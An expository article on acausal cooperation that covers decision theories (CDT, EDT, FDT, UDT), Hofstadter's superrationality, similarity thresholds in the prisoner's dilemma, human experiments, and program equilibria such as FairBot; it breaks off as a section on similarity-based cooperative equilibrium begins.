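# Acausal cooperation beyond identical copies: similar agents, distant universes and whole populations

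## Cooperation between identical agents and the theories that support it

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who cannot talk to, reward, punish or otherwise affect one another. Each agent cooperates because her own choice is evidence of what the other will choose or, on some theories, determines it. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and aims, and to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Philosophers first debated it for pairs of exact copies. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) later applied it to agents who are merely similar and who live in parts of the universe that can never exchange a signal.

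### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name "prisoner's dilemma" and the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players, one of whom is called Nora here, each choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, in dollars, come from cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in his *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

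| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nora cooperates | 3 each | Nora 0, the other 5 |
| Nora defects | Nora 5, the other 0 | 1 each |

If the other player cooperates, Nora gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, she gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. The same holds for the other player. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing her own choice alone. So if both players choose the dominant option, they get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

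Nora can make this argument knowing only her own payoffs and nothing about the other player. The game is also "one-shot", meaning the players never meet again, so neither can build a reputation or take revenge.

### Playing against an exact copy

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of Nora, with the same memories, aims and habits of reasoning, sitting in an identical room and reading the same instructions. Copies can also be software. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes two agents with identical source code. Each knows that the code will yield the same policy for both, but can learn what that policy is only by deciding. Whatever Nora does, her copy does too, so two of the four outcomes in the table are impossible, and she will leave with either three dollars or one.

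It may seem obvious that she should cooperate. Plenty of philosophers think it obvious that she should not.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Nora's act cannot change *p*, so a causal theorist uses the same *p* for both acts. Cooperating is worth 3*p* dollars, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + *p* dollars more, which is at least a dollar whatever Nora believes about the copy. Nora and the copy both defect.

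Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, held that defecting is rational however alike the players are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because neither player's choice affects whether the other defects. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the thousand. Lewis observed that one way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of her in the same predicament and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner is a replica of sorts. Lewis therefore regarded the two puzzles as one and held that the right answer to both is to take the thousand, which in the prisoners' dilemma means defecting.

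Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being chosen. An evidential theorist replaces the single *p* with the probability that the copy cooperates given that Nora does and the probability that it cooperates given that she defects. For an exact copy these are 1 and 0, so cooperating is worth 3, defecting is worth 1, and Nora cooperates. She need not think she influences the copy. MacDermott and colleagues summarize the rule as picking the action with the best "news value". Learning that she has cooperated is good news for Nora because it means the copy has cooperated too.

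EDT's support for cooperation is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. If Nora is certain that she will defect, she gives cooperating probability zero, so she cannot compare the two options by conditioning on each. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit Wolfgang Spohn with the observation that extreme prior beliefs can make an EDT agent do anything. Some evidential theorists, including Ellery Eells in his "tickle defence", also think that a reflective agent notices her own leanings before she acts, so the act gives her no further evidence. Richard Jeffrey added the requirement that a choice still look best on the assumption that the agent has settled on it. With either change, EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Lewis is right that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem, it also defects against a copy.

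Unamended EDT has a different problem. In one thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a plain mistake, because she gives up a pleasure without reducing her risk of cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) to get cooperation with copies without this drawback. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, because both devices compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this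 relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other.

Nora and her copy compute the same thing, as the calculators do. When she imagines her procedure returning "cooperate", she imagines it doing so in both rooms and gets 3, compared with 1 when she imagines it returning "defect". The lesion does not compute anything about her, so in that case she smokes. CDT and FDT use the same formal operation, an intervention that sets one variable and updates only what depends on it. CDT intervenes on the physical act, while FDT intervenes on a variable that represents the procedure's output, and the copy's act depends on that variable.

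Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a problem with this approach. If a procedure returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, so asking what would happen if it returned "defect" means reasoning about something impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out which things logically depend on which perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. This gap hardly matters for exact copies, because any adequate account will imply that identical programs give identical outputs, but it matters much more when the other agent is only somewhat similar.

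FDT also does not recommend cooperating with everyone. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an FDT agent stops cooperating when it meets a CDT agent, because the two do not share a decision function.

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asked the reader to imagine being an algorithm that receives an input and must return an output. The algorithm considers every program that might describe the world, finds each place where the program calls that same algorithm (or a logically equivalent one) on that input, and returns the output that gives the best results across all those programs. For Nora and her copy, this leads to the same comparison as FDT, 3 against 1.

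The differences show up when agents make observations. In the form that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote down, the agent first scores every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over possible histories *E* of the world, *M* is the probability of a history if the agent implements *f*, and *U* is its value. She picks the best mapping once and afterwards just applies it to whatever she sees. Suppose an experimenter labels two copies "one" and "two" and pays them only if they press different buttons. An agent who asks only what to do on seeing "one" has not yet fixed what happens on seeing "two". An agent who chooses a whole mapping can choose "one presses left, two presses right". (The reverse mapping is just as good, but identical agents break the tie identically.)

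Choosing from a prior standpoint also has stranger results. In a case Dai discussed, a fair coin lands heads and someone asks the agent for $100. Had it landed tails, a predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if she was the sort of agent who pays on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, so a UDT agent pays, even though she has already seen heads and will never receive the $10,000. UDT and FDT are hard to distinguish here. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies, and MacDermott and colleagues define FDT as not updating on observations.

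EDT, FDT and UDT are all acausal decision theories because each counts a non-causal dependence between choices as a reason for action. Leslie (1991) called this relation "quasi-causing". Someone with an exact double in the other half of the universe can quasi-cause a bird's death there by throwing a stone here. Leslie conceded that this is not true causation but thought it just as good for getting things done.

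### Why the causal theorist is unmoved

The two camps disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when she imagines acting otherwise. Lewis holds the copy's act fixed, so he considers outcomes in which the copies do different things. Nobody expects those outcomes, but someone who decides not to step off a roof also considers an outcome that never happens, and rightly so. Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed that both copies compute the same function. They think imagining that function giving two answers to the same question makes as little sense as imagining a sum coming out differently next week.

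Cooperating copies leave with three dollars each and defecting copies with one, but this does not settle the dispute between evidential and causal theorists. Evidential theorists have long asked causal theorists why they are not rich if they are so rational. The causal theorist can reply that Nora's copy was going to defect, so she could only choose between a dollar and nothing, and she took the dollar. On this view, the cooperators earned more because they were lucky enough to have partners who cooperated. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares, Wolfgang Schwarz makes the parallel point about a version of Newcomb's problem that taking one box is irrational even though most people who do so get the million.

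This dispute also applies to every extension of the copy case, because someone who would defect against her own copy has been given no reason to cooperate with a stranger in another universe.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter arrived at cooperation before FDT or UDT existed, and by different reasoning. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C or D without consulting the others. Each person's choice would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. Each would earn $57 if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D.

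Hofstadter's argument for C starts from the premise that every player relies on reasoning alone. If reasoning determines an answer to the problem, it determines the same answer for everyone, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either all rational players send C or all send D. Everyone prefers the $57 they would each get if all sent C to the $19 they would each get if all sent D, so they should send C. Hofstadter insisted that this holds even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 concludes that the other children's envelopes contained 39 all along, not that her correction changed what was in them.

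Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on without end. In a symmetric game, such players expect to choose alike, so they pick the option that works best if everyone picks it.

Hofstadter's argument reaches a verdict close to EDT's, but for quite different reasons. To an evidential theorist, the source of a correlation doesn't matter. Lewis remarked in a footnote that two prisoners may be alike because they are both rational or because they are prone to the same irrationality. EDT applies to both pairs, but Hofstadter's argument applies only to the rational pair, because it relies on all rational agents accepting a valid argument, rather than on statistics about how similar people behave.

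One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then worked out that defecting would earn him the most against such a group, and defected. He had used his own mind as a sample, but he treated his final decision as if it had no bearing on anyone else's. A consistent evidential theorist would also have asked what the decision itself indicated about the others. In the end, fourteen friends defected, earning $43 each, and six cooperated, earning $15 each. Hofstadter's claim concerns players who all rely on one another to reason his way, so the result does not refute it, but it suggests that such players are hard to find, even among clever people he had picked himself.

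Hofstadter's argument also has a gap. Lewis could agree that reason gives everyone the same answer and add that the answer is D. To get from the claim that all players will choose alike to the conclusion that each should choose what is best for all of them to choose, Hofstadter needs a further principle, that a player should judge a conclusion by what happens if everyone who reasons as she does reaches it. FDT can be read as an attempt to state that principle properly.

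### What identity supplies for free

Nora's decision is simpler when the other agent is her exact copy. The copy has the same options, so "do what I do" has a clear meaning. It also has the same payoffs, so whichever common choice is best for her is best for the copy, and they have nothing to bargain over. Because she is certain that their choices will match, she doesn't need to estimate how strongly they correlate. She only has to compare the 3 she gets if both cooperate with the 1 she gets if both defect.

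The best common choice can be a random mix of C and D. If both players roll private dice and cooperate with the same probability *q*, each expects 3*q*² + 5*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)², which simplifies to Hofstadter's 1 + 3*q* − *q*². This is highest at *q* = 1, so certain cooperation is best. If the reward for lone defection rises from 5 to 10, the expected payoff becomes 1 + 8*q* − 6*q*², which peaks at about 3.67 when *q* = ⅔. Certain cooperation is best only when the reward for mutual cooperation is at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people may each claim a billion dollars, but the prize is paid only if exactly one of them does. The best common policy is for each to claim with probability 1/20, which gives each a little under a 2% chance of winning. Even here the players have no conflict over the policy, but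 their dice must be able to fall differently, so randomizing would not help copies so exact that their dice always match.

Agents who are only partly alike lose these conveniences. They can't be certain that their choices will match, because a similar agent may still decide differently. If they face different options or stand to gain different amounts, their situations are no longer symmetric, and it is unclear which of one agent's acts corresponds to which of the other's. If several arrangements would benefit everyone and each agent prefers a different one, they no longer agree on which joint outcome to aim at.

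## How similar another agent has to be

Suppose the other player is Nora's sister instead of her copy. They grew up together and reason similarly, and Nora thinks they will probably choose alike. Evidential decision theory (EDT) can handle this case without a new principle. Nora estimates the probability that her sister will do what she does, and the payoffs determine how high that probability must be for EDT to recommend cooperating.

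### The threshold

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector. A game with these payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Hofstadter's version, called the dollar game from here on, has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

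Let *q* be the probability that the sister makes the same choice as Nora, and assume for now that *q* is the same whichever choice Nora makes. If Nora cooperates, she gets R when they match and S when they don't. If she defects, she gets P when they match and T when they don't. Her expected payoffs are therefore

cooperate: *q*R + (1 − *q*)S

defect: *q*P + (1 − *q*)T.

Cooperating is at least as good when *q*(R − P) ≥ (1 − *q*)(T − S), which rearranges to

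*q* ≥ (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

Here T − S is how much better defecting turns out if the sisters choose differently, and R − P is how much better cooperating turns out if they choose alike. In the dollar game these are 5 and 2, so the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71, where either act has an expected value of about $2.14. The expected advantage of cooperating is 7*q* − 5 dollars, which ranges from −$1.50 when *q* is 0.5 to $2 for an exact copy. Misjudging *q* slightly near the threshold costs little. If Nora cooperates when *q* is 0.70, her expected payoff is only ten cents lower than if she defects.

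T − S is larger than R − P in every prisoner's dilemma, so the threshold is always above one half. A partner who is as likely to differ from Nora as to match her is therefore never similar enough. The threshold is also always below 1, so the partner doesn't have to be an exact copy. Its value depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff in the dollar game rises from $5 to $10, the threshold rises to 10/12, or about 0.83.

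Nora can get the temptation payoff only if her sister acts differently from her, and the more alike they are, the less she can count on that. In a story by Hofstadter, two friends with the same taste in music learn of two concerts on the same night. One plans to attend the better concert and hopes her friend Jane will go to the other and report back. But Jane's report would be worth having only because they share the same taste, and that taste will lead Jane to the better concert too.

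### When the two probabilities differ

Using a single *q* assumes that the sister is equally likely to match Nora's choice whether Nora cooperates or defects. Let *x* be the probability that the sister cooperates given that Nora cooperates, and *y* the probability that she cooperates given that Nora defects. With a single *q*, *x* is *q* and *y* is 1 − *q*, so they must add up to 1. But both could be high if the sister is a generous person who usually cooperates. The correlation between the two decisions is *x* − *y*, the difference Nora's choice makes to the probability that her sister cooperates.

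The gap is all Nora needs if the payoffs are additive, meaning that cooperating costs her *c* and gives the other player *b* no matter what the other player does. She then expects *xb* − *c* from cooperating and *yb* from defecting, so cooperating is worthwhile when

(*x* − *y*)*b* ≥ *c*.

The rise in the probability that the other agent cooperates, multiplied by what that cooperation is worth to her, must at least equal the cost of helping. If helping costs her $1 and being helped is worth $10, a rise of ten percentage points is enough, whether it is from 5% to 15% or from 85% to 95%.

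The dollar game isn't additive, because defecting gains $2 against a cooperator and only $1 against a defector. Nora should cooperate there when 3*x* ≥ 1 + 4*y*. If her cooperation raises the chance that her sister cooperates from 5% to 45%, she should cooperate, because cooperating is worth $1.35 on average and defecting $1.20. If it raises the chance from 50% to 90%, also 40 points, she should defect, because cooperating is worth $2.70 and defecting $3.00. In games like this, Nora has to know how likely her sister is to cooperate if Nora defects, as well as how much her own choice changes that chance.

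### Why "90% alike" is not a value of *q*

Suppose somebody tells Nora that she and a stranger are 90% alike. Whether she should set *q* at 0.9 depends on what the 90% measures. If she does set it there, she will cooperate, because 0.9 is well above 0.71.

Shared traits or lines of code don't reliably show whether two agents will make the same decision. Two programs can share nine lines in ten and never give the same answer, because the last line of one reverses it. Programs written in different languages, without a line in common, can compute the same function. Lewis allowed for this when he described a good replica of a person as one that matches the original "in the respects relevant to my decision". A pattern of beads on an abacus might qualify, however little it resembles the person in other ways.

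A record of past agreement doesn't give *q* either. Suppose researchers have watched many people play the dollar game once each and found that two randomly chosen players make the same choice nine times in ten. If 95% of people defect, each for reasons unconnected with anyone else's, two strangers match with probability 0.95² + 0.05², which is 0.905. Yet the stranger cooperates with probability 5% whatever Nora does, so she can expect 15 cents from cooperating and $1.20 from defecting. Putting 0.905 into the formula would have led to the advice that she cooperate. The formula assumes that a match is equally likely whichever act she chooses, but here the probability of a match is 95% if she defects and 5% if she cooperates.

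Nora should cooperate if "90% alike" means that there is a 90% chance that the stranger will reason as she does and reach the same decision, and a 10% chance that he decides in some unrelated way. Let *m* be the chance that he mirrors her, and *z* the chance that an unrelated player cooperates. Then *x* is *m* + (1 − *m*)*z* and *y* is (1 − *m*)*z*, so the correlation is exactly *m*. For the dollar game, the condition becomes 3*m* ≥ 1 + (1 − *m*)*z*. So *m* must be at least 1/3 if unrelated players always defect, 3/7 if they toss a coin, and 1/2 if they always cooperate. These figures are well below 5/7 because even a coin-tosser matches Nora half the time, and matches of that sort give her no reason to cooperate.

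The arithmetic is easy once Nora has *m*, but *m* is hard to find because it depends on what could make a stranger's reasoning track hers.

### Lewis and the poor replica

Lewis argued that the similarity required can be very low. He thought Newcomb's problem requires only that the million dollars depend on some process whose outcome could justify a prediction of the player's choice. No one has to make that prediction before the choice, or at all. A replica's choice is one such process. A fellow prisoner may not be a close replica, but "even a poor replica may have some significant degree of predictive power".

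Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma is an additive game in which each player can either take $1,000 or cooperate by leaving it, which gives the other player $1,000,000. Lewis defined the replica's "average estimated reliability" as the average of two probabilities, that the players match given that the agent takes the thousand and that they match given that he leaves it. Leaving the thousand has the higher evidential expected value when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the thousand's value to the million's. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005. The formula for *q* gives the same number, and the cost-benefit rule gives an equivalent condition, that the rise in probability exceeds a tenth of a percentage point.

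Taking the average also avoids the mistake about past agreement. For the strangers who defect 95% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. These average to one half, so the strangers fall short of Lewis's standard, as they should.

The bar is this low because of the payoffs. A million dollars is a thousand times the cost of providing it, and few real dilemmas are so lopsided. Lewis noted that *r* may be higher if additional money matters less to people who already have a lot. If the thousand were worth a tenth as much to Nora as the million, she would need an average of 0.55. He also conceded in a footnote that some pairs won't meet even this low bar, because the two agents are too different, because both tend to choose at random, or because *r* is too high. In those cases, evidential and causal theorists would agree on taking the thousand.

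None of this persuaded Lewis to cooperate. He wanted to show that the dispute over Newcomb's problem can't be dismissed as one over "goofball cases", because prisoner's dilemmas between roughly similar people are common. Causal decision theory (CDT) has no threshold, because a causal theorist uses the same number for both *x* and *y*. The rise is then zero, and in an additive game cooperating loses exactly *c* whatever that number is. A *q* of 0.99 gives her no more reason to cooperate than a *q* of 0.51, so partial similarity adds nothing to either side's case.

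### What people do

The friends who played Hofstadter's game in 1983 had very little information on which to base their choices. He told them by letter that they were all about equally bright and asked each to phone in an answer the same day. Fourteen of the twenty defected.

Several of the defectors gave the standard dominance argument. Sidney Nagel said that his choice wasn't going to affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. Robert Axelrod, whose research showed how well cooperative strategies do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once. The cooperators are a bigger problem for Hofstadter, because the reasons he quotes from them have nothing to do with similarity. Daniel Dennett said that he would enjoy $3 earned through cooperation more than $10 earned through defection. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal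 to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin.

Hofstadter later wished that his letter had stressed the players' rationality. Oesterheld distinguishes two letters that a game master might send, neither of which Hofstadter's friends received. The participants learn from the first that they are all highly rational, and from the second that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. The second letter gives them much more direct grounds for a high *q*.

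His friends were also alike in being predictable as a group, which is easy to confuse with correlation. After seven calls, five had defected and two had cooperated, and Hofstadter observed that anyone willing to extrapolate would forecast about fourteen defections to six, which was the final result. Such a forecast requires only a stable rate of defection. Two players picked at random from the twenty would have made the same choice 56% of the time, and players who each defected independently with probability 0.7 would match 58% of the time, so the split is no evidence that one friend's choice carried information about another's.

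Ilan Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, developed a theory of behaviour called "subjective expected relative similarity". In this theory, a player estimates the probability that the two players' choices will match and cooperates if the estimate exceeds a "similarity threshold" calculated from the payoffs. *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) gives the threshold for the prisoner's dilemma as (T − S)/(T − S + R − P), the same as the one derived above for Nora.

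| Game | T, R, P, S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 1,001,000; 1,000,000; 1,000; 0 | 0.5005 |
| Fischer and Savranevski, low | 20, 16, 4, 1 | 0.61 |
| Hofstadter | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.71 |
| Fischer and Savranevski, high | 20, 16, 12, 1 | 0.83 |

Fischer and Savranevski recruited 504 students and assigned each pair at random to one of eight games, two of them prisoner's dilemmas. Before playing, the partners sat side by side and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols recorded a basketball player's hits and misses or the tosses of a coin. The experimenter displayed only the last six guesses, which gave the students some idea of how their partners thought. They then went to separate cubicles, made a single choice in the game, and sealed it in an envelope. Before learning the outcome, each student marked on an unnumbered line how closely the partner's thought processes resembled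 their own.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 73.6% of players cooperated when the threshold was low and 43.5% when it was high. Of the players whose marks on the line fell in the upper half of the scale, 64.5% cooperated, compared with 46.8% of those in the lower half. The results went the same way in "chicken" and "battle of the sexes", the other two kinds of game Fischer and Savranevski tested.

Both findings fit the theory, but the one about payoffs is weak evidence for it. The two prisoner's dilemmas differ only in P, which is 4 in one and 12 in the other. Defecting is safer when P is 12, and a student could respond to that without thinking about similarity. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) ran four one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in R. As R rose, cooperation rose from 23% to 60%, and participants guessed that more of the others would cooperate. Raising R lowers the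 similarity threshold, so the theory predicts this too, but so does the simpler idea that people risk cooperating when it pays more and they expect others to cooperate.

The finding about perceived similarity bears more directly on the theory, but Fischer and Savranevski measured similarity without manipulating it, and they measured it after the choice. Students therefore had a motive to see their partners as more similar if they had just cooperated and less similar if they had just defected. Fischer and Savranevski cite earlier experiments in which cues such as matching choices or a shared nationality increased cooperation, which makes it less likely that rationalization explains the whole effect. They assume only that a higher similarity mark goes with a higher expectation of choosing alike. Because the marks aren't probabilities, the data can't show whether people switch from defecting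 to cooperating at 0.61, 0.83 or some other probability.

Affection complicates matters further, because people tend to like those who resemble them. Koch, Dorrough and colleagues had 583 members of 30 American social groups play a one-time prisoner's dilemma with a member of each group, knowing only that the other player belonged to that group. Players expected more cooperation from groups they saw as similar to their own in social standing and political outlook, and cooperated more with them. An evidential theorist would look for that expectation. But goodwill towards similar people would produce the same behaviour, and the payoffs in the table leave out how much a player cares about what happens to the other.

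There is better evidence that people treat their own choices as a guide to other people's. In *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) studied over a thousand people in a game where one of two players should make a sacrifice and it is wasteful for both to. Each player wants the other to make the opposite choice, yet people tended to expect the other to choose as they did. Krueger and colleagues see nothing magical in this, because they regard a person's own choice as a sample of one from the population, which gives her some evidence about the rest. That is close to the evidential theorist's *x* and *y*, although someone can hold such expectations and still think, as Nagel does, that they are irrelevant to what she should do.

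Fischer and Savranevski describe their rule as one that maximizes payoffs, but a causal theorist would dispute that. If partners in the low-threshold game had chosen independently, each cooperating at the observed rate of 73.6%, they would have matched 61% of the time, almost exactly the threshold, yet cooperators would have averaged 12.0 points and defectors 15.8. If partners' choices were closely tied instead, cooperators could have come out ahead. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the partners of cooperators cooperated more often than the partners of defectors. Even if they did, by a wide margin, Lewis could still point out that, whatever the rate of cooperation, every cooperator would have earned three or four points more by defecting against the partner she actually had.

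## Where a correlation between different agents could come from

Nora can work out from the payoffs how strong a correlation she needs, but not whether a stranger's decision is correlated with hers at all. Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a source of such correlation in a decision procedure that both agents run, in programs that can read each other, in a signal of how similar the agents are, and just in what each agent believes about the other.

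### A shared decision procedure

Treutlein (2023) notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that some variants of CDT, like EDT and FDT, recommend cooperating with an exact copy. FDT can also handle doubt about whether the other agent is a copy. Suppose there is a chance *m* that a stranger runs exactly Nora's function, and that otherwise he decides in some unrelated way. Setting her function's output then sets his choice with probability *m*, so the condition for cooperating is the same as under EDT for a stranger who might mirror her. Treutlein treats uncertainty about similarity in much the same way, as part of an agent's beliefs about which other agents exist. The hard case is a stranger who is known to run a different function that merely resembles hers.

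Changing one digit in Yudkowsky and Soares's calculator example shows the difficulty. Suppose one calculator works out 6288 + 1048 and shows 7336, while the other works out 6288 + 1049 and shows 7337. What would the second have shown if the first had shown 7400? The answer is 7401 if we keep the rule that adding 1 to one of the numbers adds 1 to the sum, but 7337 if we keep the second sum as a separate fact. The supposition contradicts arithmetic, so we can't use arithmetic to decide which to keep. This question doesn't arise in the original example, where both calculators work on the same sum.

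Whether two agents' outputs agree doesn't determine whether one depends on the other. A program that always returns the opposite of Nora's decision never agrees with her, yet its output depends entirely on hers.

A part shared by the two procedures may not give Nora a reason to cooperate under FDT, even if it correlates her choice with her sister's. Suppose that Nora and her sister both begin by judging, in exactly the same way, whether the argument for cooperating is sound, and that each then weighs some considerations of her own. Under EDT, Nora's final choice is evidence about that shared judgement, and so about her sister's choice. Under FDT, if Nora imagines setting the output of her whole procedure, the intervention changes only what depends on that output. The shared judgement comes earlier, so it stays as it was, and so does her sister's choice. The judgement then has the same role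 as the lesion in the smoking case.

Nora could instead imagine setting the output of the shared judgement. Her sister's choice would then tend to change along with her own, so cooperating might benefit her. But FDT has no agreed rule for which step of her reasoning counts as the one she is deciding, and whether she has a reason to cooperate depends on which step is chosen.

### Programs that read each other

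Game theorists have made more progress by letting the agents inspect one another. In a program game, each player submits a computer program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then cooperates or defects on its player's behalf. Moshe Tennenholtz studied these games in 2004 and called a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a "program equilibrium".

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard both described it in the 1980s. If the other player submits this program in the dollar game, Nora gets $3 by submitting it too. If she submits any other program, the other player's program will defect and she will get at most $1.

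A causal theorist can accept this argument, because Nora's choice of program affects what the other program does. Program games therefore avoid Lewis's objection, but they answer a different question, namely what a designer should build when others will read the design. An agent who already exists, and whose choice the other player can't inspect, still has to decide whether correlation without influence is a reason to cooperate.

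The copy-only program is also very strict, so two versions that differ in a single irrelevant character defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of approved partners, but then the programmer has done all the reasoning about whom to trust. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

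Barasz and colleagues replaced simulation with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on a proof about the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection look equally consistent.

Two FairBots written by different people cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove that a statement is true *if* it is provable, then they also prove the statement itself. To apply it, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

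1. The second FairBot cooperates if A is provable, so if A is provable, B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true. Both facts follow from the programs' code, so the axioms prove them.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable. By step 1, B and A are then both true.
3. The axioms therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

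Each program finds the proof, so both cooperate. No parallel argument leads to mutual defection, because a FairBot searches only for a proof of cooperation and defects if it finds none. Vladimir Slepnev found the original argument, and Barasz and colleagues adapted it to show that the programs don't have to be identical. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate with each other, and so do some FairBots that use different axioms. As long as its axioms prove only truths, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

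A program that must check every possible proof might never finish. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to a large fixed length.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated whatever it did. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, like that of a person with a cold who goes out and infects her friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. No program does best against every opponent, though, because for any program someone can write another that cooperates with everything except that one.

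In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way for programs to simulate each other without looping forever. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, they start a chain of simulations, but each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so with ε at 1% the average chain is a hundred runs long. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies that, and so on back to the beginning, so both programs cooperate with certainty. With more than two players, one run can start a tree of further runs. These trees also end with probability one for the programs analysed in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

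The probability ε must not be too large. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. An unconditional defector who meets the simulating program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. This is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3. The rule for additive games gives the same answer. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so the correlation must be at least 1/3. The simulating program cooperates with probability 1 against a cooperator and ε against a defector, so the correlation is 1 − ε.

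FairBot and the simulating program have almost nothing in common as programs, but Oesterheld proved that they cooperate with each other. The simulating program copies whatever FairBot does, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will. Together, these facts satisfy the condition of Löb's theorem. PrudentBot also cooperates with them, if its requirement that others defect against defectors allows for the ε. The program that cooperates only with copies of itself doesn't cooperate with any of them.

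Another program in this family, which Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described in 2022, comes closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. This gives "what follows if I cooperate" an exact meaning even for procedures that aren't identical, which FDT doesn't do in general. But because the method requires a proof, it doesn't cover cases where the link is only probable, such as when Nora's sister is only somewhat likely to follow her.

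These results also require the agents to have access to each other's source code. Barasz and colleagues describe their perfectly reliable exchange of code as artificial, note that the computations might be intractably long, and claim only to have shown that such cooperation is possible. Agents in separate universes can't exchange code, so each would have to rely on its own model of the other.

### A number for how different they are

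Much less information than the other agent's code can be enough for cooperation. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study a game in which two players, called principals, each submit a policy. Each policy receives one number, which measures how different the two policies are and usually includes some random noise, and chooses an action based on that number alone.

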